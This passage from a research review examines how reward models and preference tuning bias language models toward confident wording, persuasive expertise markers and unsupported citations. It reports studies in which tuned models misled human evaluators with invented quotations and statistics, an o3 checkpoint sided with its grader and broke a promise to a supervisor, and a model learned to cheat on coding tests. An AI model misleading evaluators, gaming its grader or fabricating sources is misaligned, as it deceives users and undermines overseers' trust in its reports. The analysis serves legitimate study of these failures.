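This worked fairly well for length, hedges and position. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. After the hedge direction was removed, the reward models tended to give higher scores to direct answers on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and to hedged answers where they had not. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which their general tendency to score hedged answers lower had hidden.

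The side effects were small. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before the repair, 70.1% after removing the hedge direction and 69.3% after removing all three directions. Passing the formal test means little, because it allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. The observed losses, however, were under one point. In a more practical test, the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each math problem. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of their choices from 62.1% to 62.8%.

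A direction can also contain useful information. For the confidence labels, removing the direction fully cut the Llama-based Skywork model's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of it left the correlation unchanged. Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse, apparently because the same direction underlies both. They also classed model-specific style as hard to correct, since it is entangled with content and may have many sources that vary with the question.

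Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues also did not tune any language models against the five reward models, so they do not show how much of each bias a tuned model would pick up.

### Do tuned models mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on that question. The researchers tuned small models for two tasks and asked people to judge the results. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes per question. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct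 and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues tuned the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments in this task or a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

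| | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not getting lazy.

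The tuned model persuaded evaluators partly through signs of expertise. On a question about the effects of making academic journals free to read, the untuned model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs, while the tuned model defended it with invented quotations full of economic statistics and researchers' names. One evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In other cases, the tuned model argued consistently for one wrong answer where the untuned model had switched between the two options. Tuning affected programs differently, making wrong ones harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote.

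Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of them no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument without access to the passage, so it had little basis for the score except how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each tuned model gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

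They then repeated the training with the general reward model but gave the full story to both the reward model and the language model. They also replaced the language model, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

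Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they cannot say whether evaluators would have found the corrected model's mistakes more convincing. The new base model and prompts may also have contributed to the different result. When they kept both changes but again shortened the stories and left the passage out of the reward model's input, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not fully explain the original decline in accuracy. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but they did not rerun that task.

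In reply to the critique, the original team said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate flawed supervision, since people with little time cannot check a long article either. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that they had never trained or prompted the model to deceive. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presented its setup as standard practice without disclosing these choices. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, but few readers would have realized what that meant for the results.

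The reply is reasonable about the reward model but less so about the language model. Developers may have to rely on raters who have not read everything, but they have little reason to train a model on questions while hiding the text it needs to answer them. The human results are still valid for these particular models. After tuning, people approved more wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them. The reading experiment shows what happens when a in the reward formula is close to zero and the model cannot find the right answer. The corrected run shows that a model can improve a great deal when both obstacles are gone. Neither experiment measures how often ordinary preference tuning makes wrong answers more persuasive, though even the critique accepts that the incentive is real. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence, but its reward was a crude stand-in for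 human judgment.

### When a program does the grading

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled the evaluators far less than after the original training. This suggests that rewarding correctness could help on tasks with checkable answers, but a reward that ignores signs of expertise can still increase them if they tend to occur with correct answers.

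Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with an equation from evolutionary biology. If s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common whenever answers with that trait become more probable, whatever the reward was for. The equation accounts for a change between two versions of a model but does not predict the rest of training.

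To test it, they trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right at least 50% of the time, it learned to follow them, and in a separate test it followed almost every wrong suggestion. A suggestion that is right half the time is better than guessing among four options. In this experiment, rewarding only correct answers turned that useful cue into a fixed habit. A model that is better at arithmetic would presumably rely less on the suggestions, and a suggestion in the question isn't the same thing as a marker in the answer.

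Longer training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a single run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so it was different from the preference tuning described above.

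A model that aims to please its grader behaves like one that aims to help its user as long as the grader and the user want the same thing. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Python treats both kinds of quotation mark alike, so the choice is purely one of style. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more than the second does, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

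Later versions sided more with the grader on average across three such style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, whether the opposing preference belonged to users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little across versions when two of these other parties disagreed. Later versions are therefore unlikely to have just become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected all the pairs. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

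The researchers then had the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate comparison, the average shift in the open model gpt-oss-120b's coding style towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on coding tests.

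This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the finished o3 had further training. In the reward formula, tuning builds in whatever markers the reward model favored, and they stay the same until the next round. The late version of o3, by contrast, changed its style according to what it believed about the grader. A model that did the same with expertise markers could add citations for a grader it expected to count them and leave out hedges for one it expected to penalize them.

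## Confident wording and hedges that do not track what the model knows

Leaving out a hedge matters only if readers could have learned something about the answer from it. Whether they could depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the model answers a given kind of question correctly. Internal probability is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which researchers read from its next-token probabilities or estimate by asking the same question many times. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds.

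Suppose the doctor who asked about p = 0.03 puts many questions of three kinds to an invented model.

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Internal probability | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly misread statistics, such as p = 0.03 | 10% | 95% | "It means" |
| Standard terms, such as "double-blind" | 99% | 99% | "It may mean" |
| Details of obscure earlier trials | 30% | 30% | "It was" |

The model has learned a popular misreading of p-values, so it gives answer B's definition almost every time. Its firm wording matches the internal probability it assigns to that definition, but the definition is wrong, so the wording is far too firm and the probability far too high. When the model hedges about standard terms, it casts doubt on answers it almost always gets right. For obscure trials, its internal probability is a good guide to accuracy, but readers can't tell that probability from the wording.

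Better wording could fix the answers about standard terms and obscure trials, because the model's internal probability is already right. For the answers about p-values, the internal probability is itself wrong, so a model that reported it faithfully would still mislead the doctor. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to state which signal they are testing, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

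### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to find out how certain a model claims to be is to ask it for a number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On the eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared these ratings with the model's internal probability, measured by its relative preference for the option it chose. The two should rise and fall together from one question to the next, but their average correlation was only 0.135. At that correlation, one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

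The correlation was higher, at 0.48, for averages over whole tasks and prompts, but someone who wants to send doubtful answers to a human checker has to pick out individual answers. The link is weak partly because many models give nearly the same score every time. The smaller base models often answered 8 or 10, which makes it hard to distinguish a guess from a known fact. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt raised the scores without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities.

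Zhang and colleagues also compared the scores with correctness, using the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The formula sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group b of n_b answers, and averages the gaps. The error was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for models tuned as assistants. Tuning may not explain all of the difference, because the base models saw two examples of the answer format and the tuned models received only instructions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Tian and colleagues found the opposite for stated percentages. Preference tuning improved the calibration of those percentages but worsened the calibration of token probabilities.

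A model's internal probabilities can help identify correct answers even when its stated confidence does not. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured both in conversations, using the probability each model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its own proposed answer was true. That probability ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the changes followed the length of the conversation rather than any new evidence.

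### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate and see only the hedges it adds by itself. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, coded those hedges in five open models' answers to 142 factual questions. Each question came in a complete form and in one that did not name the person or thing it was about, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?"

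The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives a hedge a likelihood ratio of 0.45 (right to wrong). Hedges did carry information, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with about 44% of all attempted answers. But hedges were rare, and 40.2% of answers without one were also wrong, so a reader learned very little from the absence of a hedge.

When the name was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0%. They hedged 27.3% of the wrong guesses, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing name or stated an assumption about it.

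Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and used the lowest reasoning settings, either of which may have reduced hedging. The two raters agreed only moderately about the wording at first, then perfectly after rereading the definitions and rescoring everything they had both rated. Models differed a good deal in how often they hedged when wrong. Gemma 4 31B did not hedge in 61% of its wrong answers, compared with 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

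*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports more favorable evidence on the hedges that do appear. It had two open models state what they knew in a separate "as far as I know" claim, and grouped the claims by wording.

| Wording of the claim | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
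| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls in the right order for both models. But 67% of the Qwen model's claims and 29% of the Llama model's contained none of these phrases. These plain claims were right about 60% of the time, and nothing in them distinguished the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. A reader could then learn what the word means when that model writes it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker requirement. They assigned each hedge the average confidence of the sentences in which a model used it:

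value of a hedge = average of conf(s) over all sentences s with that hedge

conf(s) = 1 − (share of repeated answers that contradict s)

Suppose a model writes "I think the bridge opened in 1932" and then answers the same question 20 more times. If 6 of those answers contradict the date, the sentence has a confidence of 0.70. Liu and Cohan calculated confidence this way for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They instructed the models to use at most one hedge per sentence, and only when uncertain.

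Within one dataset, the values were fairly dependable, differing from the confidence of new sentences by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied them to other datasets, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what its hedges meant on one subject could not rely on that meaning in another.

Different hedges also had similar values. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean. The two Gemini 3 models were at the low end, where a typical hedge would be only about 0.06 from a mean of 0.80. Confidence in individual sentences varied much more, generally from 0 to 1.

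The order of the hedges seemed more stable, with a rank correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for most models. However, Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Excluding that option lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed the result for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the models in this comparison therefore distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones much better than they distinguished one hedge from another. Within a model family, larger models used hedges more consistently but with even less separation between them. A prompt that told models to draw on their own sense of uncertainty further reduced the separation in all four models that received it.

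Repeated answers show only how consistent a model is, so a misconception that it repeats every time counts as high confidence. The test therefore compares the model's wording with its internal probability and does not measure accuracy. In the invented table, it would flag the answers about obscure trials and pass the ones about p-values.

### Certainty that changes in rewriting

People also use models to rewrite other people's writing. The rewrite should keep the source's level of certainty, even if the model's own answer would be more or less certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change that level. One radiology report said a heart "appears top normal in size", and a model's paraphrase said its size was normal.

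If c(x) is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change from the original x_o to the model's version x_M is

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

and certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues did not try to measure c directly. They asked an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which of two unlabeled texts stated the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie.

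To check the judge, 129 people compared the texts in 240 pairs. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human view, while a single annotator's correlation with the average of the others was 0.34. The judge therefore predicts the average view at least as well as a typical annotator does, but the annotators' disagreement makes that average a rather vague standard.

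The main experiment used five models, most of them small and cheap. They paraphrased 397 scientific findings and rewrote them as news stories, then paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. The rate of distorted certainty ranged from 12.5% when GPT-5.4 nano simplified radiology sentences to about 75% when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote news. By the same judge's ratings, journalists' versions of these findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases. The journalists worked under different conditions, but the gap suggests that the models did more than copy the habits of science news.

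Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the science tasks and lowered it more often in radiology. Some of the imbalance might come from the choice of sources, because a sentence full of hedges can hardly become less certain. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the most hesitant scientific findings with an equal number of the most confident ones. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the hesitant findings more certain and 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain.

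Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in radiology. When Claude Haiku 4.5 kept paraphrasing its own output, 20% of sentences were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly level. In the science task, nearly all the change came in the first round, perhaps because its sentences have only about a third as many hedges to lose as the radiology sentences.

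Belem and colleagues later ran two of the tasks on larger models. The table splits their distortion rates into increases and decreases.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
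| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |

Larger models still had this problem, but its direction changed in news writing, where GPT-5.4 made claims less certain about twice as often as it made them more certain. In radiology paraphrases, it still made claims more certain far more often than less certain. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are a better guide to the kind of error than to its present rate.

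The low agreement among annotators makes the absolute rates doubtful, because a judge that notices differences most readers would miss raises every figure. It casts less doubt on the direction of the change, because random errors would add increases and decreases in equal numbers and pull the ratio towards 1.

Belem and colleagues reduced distortion somewhat by telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Average distortion in the science tasks fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty close to balance, and about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

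Belem and colleagues found almost no relation between the models' stated views on the scientific findings and how the models changed the strength of the claims (rank correlation of about −0.1), so belief in a claim does not appear to explain why models strengthen it. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of each kind of writing, since science journalism tends to drop hedges and radiology reports grade them carefully. Preference tuning is another possible cause, because reward models score hedged answers lower. The experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

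### Performed hesitancy

Models also hedge in ways that give the reader no useful information. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes grounded hedges from performed hesitancy. A grounded hedge gives a degree of likelihood, a condition or a source, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy." Performed hesitancy sounds just as careful but gives no source of doubt. Bakhshi's examples include calling a question "deeply nuanced" and saying that two views are compatible "from a certain perspective" without specifying which one.

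Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative essays: 75 by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four language models combined. All the human essays predate the release of ChatGPT. The last row of the table shows the ratio of the average densities.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded hedges per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
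| Grounded hedges for each performed one | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' essays as in either human group's, but the models also used more grounded hedges than the non-experts did. The four models did not differ significantly on any of the study's combined scores.

One of those combined scores obscures this result. Bakhshi divides the density of grounded hedges by the density of performed ones plus 1, which gives 0.27 for experts, 0.17 for non-experts and 0.22 for models. The densities are per sentence and far below 1, so performed hedges barely change the denominator and the score depends mostly on grounded ones. The models fall between the two human groups on this score, but they come last on the plain ratio of grounded to performed hedges. Bakhshi also reads a score above 1 as a sign that grounded hedges outweigh performed ones, but all three groups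 score far below 1 even though grounded hedges are more common in each.

The larger difficulty is that Bakhshi's prompt told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks this led the models to use more grounded hedges and fewer performed ones, so that ordinary output would look worse. The opposite is at least as plausible, because a model told to show uncertainty in an essay on a question it can argue either way may well write that the matter is complex. The instruction could also explain why 24% of the models' essays ended on an open question, compared with 3% of the experts'. A second set of essays written without the instruction would settle the point, but the study doesn't include one.

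A language model did the labeling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against human coders. The distinction is hard for any annotator to draw. "It depends on how one defines causation" is empty if the essay moves on, but useful if the next sentence gives two definitions and what follows from each. A labeler that works sentence by sentence could count the hedge as performed in both cases. The doubled density is a reason to look further, but it does not establish how models hedge without being asked.

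### Hedges as courtesy and convention

All of these tests treat a hedge as a report of uncertainty. In conversation, people often hedge for other reasons, as Ulmer and colleagues explain in their review of the linguistic research. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" softens a criticism the speaker may be quite sure of. People hedge more when they talk to a superior or discuss serious consequences, and a hedge limits the blame if they turn out to be wrong. Hedges are also imprecise. In studies of how people use and understand "possible", the word corresponded to probabilities from 17% to 89%.

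Models pick up some of these habits. Ulmer and colleagues had six commercial models answer the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. The same model's calibration on these questions varied drastically from role to role. The models were from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

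Hedging can come from the training text alone. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 318 million parameters, trained on Classical Chinese, in which officials would call themselves foolish and ignorant out of politeness. Without any preference tuning, the model expressed uncertainty more often when answering questions within its training material (8.3% of answers) than when answering unfamiliar ones (3.5%).

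Some hedges on well-known facts are correct. "This drug may cause drowsiness" is accurate if the drug makes only some patients drowsy. The "may" describes the patients, and removing it would make the sentence false. A test that counts every "may" on a reliable fact as a calibration error would therefore exaggerate the problem. Qualifying every clause also makes a text hard to follow and the important doubt easy to miss. Percentages are not an easy substitute, because they can suggest more precision than the model has.

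Polite hedges make real doubt harder to recognize, though, if both use the same words. If the models tested by Sadi and colleagues added a polite hedge to half of the answers that had none, hedges would appear in about 56% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio would move from 0.45 to 0.89. Tact can also lead models to withhold information. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Politeness can justify surplus hedges, but it gives no reason to state a wrong date or dose flatly, and wrong answers without a hedge are the larger problem in the data.

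### Answering or declining at the frontier

The strongest models of late 2026 know much more, so they have less reason to be unsure, but they still differ widely in how they handle hard questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and leaves out questions that most models had already mastered. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.

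Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer roughly 70% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, or about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

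Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same trade-off. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net score was about the same. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. The model's internal probability may then be sound even though its wording conveys the opposite.

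## Citations that add credibility without support

Unlike a hedge, a citation points to something outside the answer that readers can check. This can make it persuasive even to people who never look it up.

The citation in answer B supports the sentence it appears in. The American Statistical Association's statement advises against relying on the p-value alone, which is roughly what that sentence recommends. But the wrong definition comes just before that sentence, and a reader may take the citation as support for both.

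Citations can also fail to support the claims they are attached to. The table shows four ways this could have happened if answer B had cited a source for its definition.

| Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An article with a plausible title that no journal ever published |
| The source exists, but the citation misdescribes it | The Association's statement with the wrong authors or an invented quotation |
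| The source is on topic but does not support the claim | A real trial report that gives p-values without defining them |
| The source contradicts the claim | The Association's statement, correctly identified |

Someone checking a citation can catch a nonexistent source by searching a database and wrong authors by looking at the catalog entry. But they have to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

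A corrected citation can still fail to support its claim. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes the Delaware case Leiske v. Kidd, in which a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and did not verify its citations. After the other side complained of invented quotations, the lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the cited decisions still did not support the brief's claims.

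### Writing from memory and searching first

A model learns the format of references more readily than it learns who wrote a particular paper, so when it writes from memory, it may fill the format with likely names and title words. The resulting citation may be to a paper that does not exist, or it may give a real paper the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, gives an example with a real title, the right venue and entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field.

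*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in a much larger sample. Real researchers named in invented references in arXiv preprints had 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A model that guesses names it has often seen would produce this pattern.

A model can also reproduce a reference perfectly but have learned little about the paper's contents. It may then cite the paper for a claim guessed from the title. A paper that refutes a popular belief is especially risky, because its title tends to appear in texts that discuss the belief, and the model may cite it as support for that belief.

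A model that searches before it writes can copy references instead of reconstructing them, which should make nonexistent sources rarer. Matching each claim to the right page is harder. A model that combines dozens of passages can merge facts from two of them, attach a claim to the wrong one, or add something from memory and give it the nearest citation. It can also drop a source's "may", as in the rewriting experiments of Belem and colleagues, and so make a stronger claim than the source supports.

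Research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, can lose the support for their claims between steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each sentence of a report back to the notes behind it. Sometimes the notes do not support the sentence. In other cases they do, but a citation is missing from the notes or the final sentence, or the sentence cites only some of the sources it needs. A missing citation makes a well-supported claim harder to check but does not make it wrong.

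Agents can also cite real papers from the wrong field. *BizSage* (2026), a paper on a research agent for business studies, checked the citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. A competing system, InternAgent-1.5, had only five nonexistent references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. A tool that checks only whether references exist would pass all of these unrelated references.

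### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well citations do their job:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims with enough support from their citations / all claims that need support

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims that need a source. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claim. Precision, the share of citations that support their claim, is 6/8, or 75%. Recall, the share of claims that have support, is 6/10, or 60%. If the model gives each of the other two claims a source that is on topic but doesn't support it, the answer looks fully documented, but recall stays at 60% and precision falls to 6/10, or 60%.

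Either measure can mislead by itself. An answer that keeps only one of the good citations has 100% precision but 10% recall. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true, since a source that supports a claim can be wrong and a claim with no citation can be right.

### How accurately search assistants cite

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured something close to citation precision. They gave 14 models web search, had them write research reports, and paired each sentence with its citations. A program tested whether each link worked, and AI judges decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for six of the models.

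| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will nearly always find what looks like a proper source. But for half of these models, most of the cited pages do not support the claims they are attached to.

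The scoring may make the problem look worse than it is. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences without one, even if it belongs only to the last. The judge also fails claims when it is uncertain. The sample may also be small. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but their success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, fit 30 questions per model, not 130. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, these problems alone would not explain the wide gap between the best and worst models, since all the models went through the same scoring.

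When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the cited pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer reports with fewer citations per sentence could also lower the share under this scoring, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

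Some of the web addresses that language models cite don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested addresses cited by ten older models and agents. They classed an address as probably invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% (of 641) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% (of 11,309) for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. OpenAI's research agent had more dead links than most (10.1% of 4,121), but about two thirds of them had archived copies, which showed that the pages had once existed.

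Rao and colleagues' figures are probably not the lower bounds they claim, because the archive has gaps and a real page that it never saved counts as invented. They also tested a simple remedy, which was to let newer models call a link checker and revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker does not test whether a working page supports the claim.

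Searching specialized databases does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools that search before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Fabricated references in courts

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in Mata v. Avianca for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. Most involve people who represent themselves. The count comes from a public database by the researcher Damien Charlotin. According to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Lee (2026) notes in *100 UK AI Hallucination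 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month.

These counts don't show how often a filing written with AI contains a fake case, because no one knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many invented cases go unnoticed. Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers court decisions, not all fake citations, and includes some cases where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The total could be rising because more people use AI, because judges and opponents check citations more, or because the people who file have developed worse habits.

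### Fabricated references in scientific papers

Rates of fabricated citations are easier to estimate for scientific papers because databases index most of the literature. In an audit for The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

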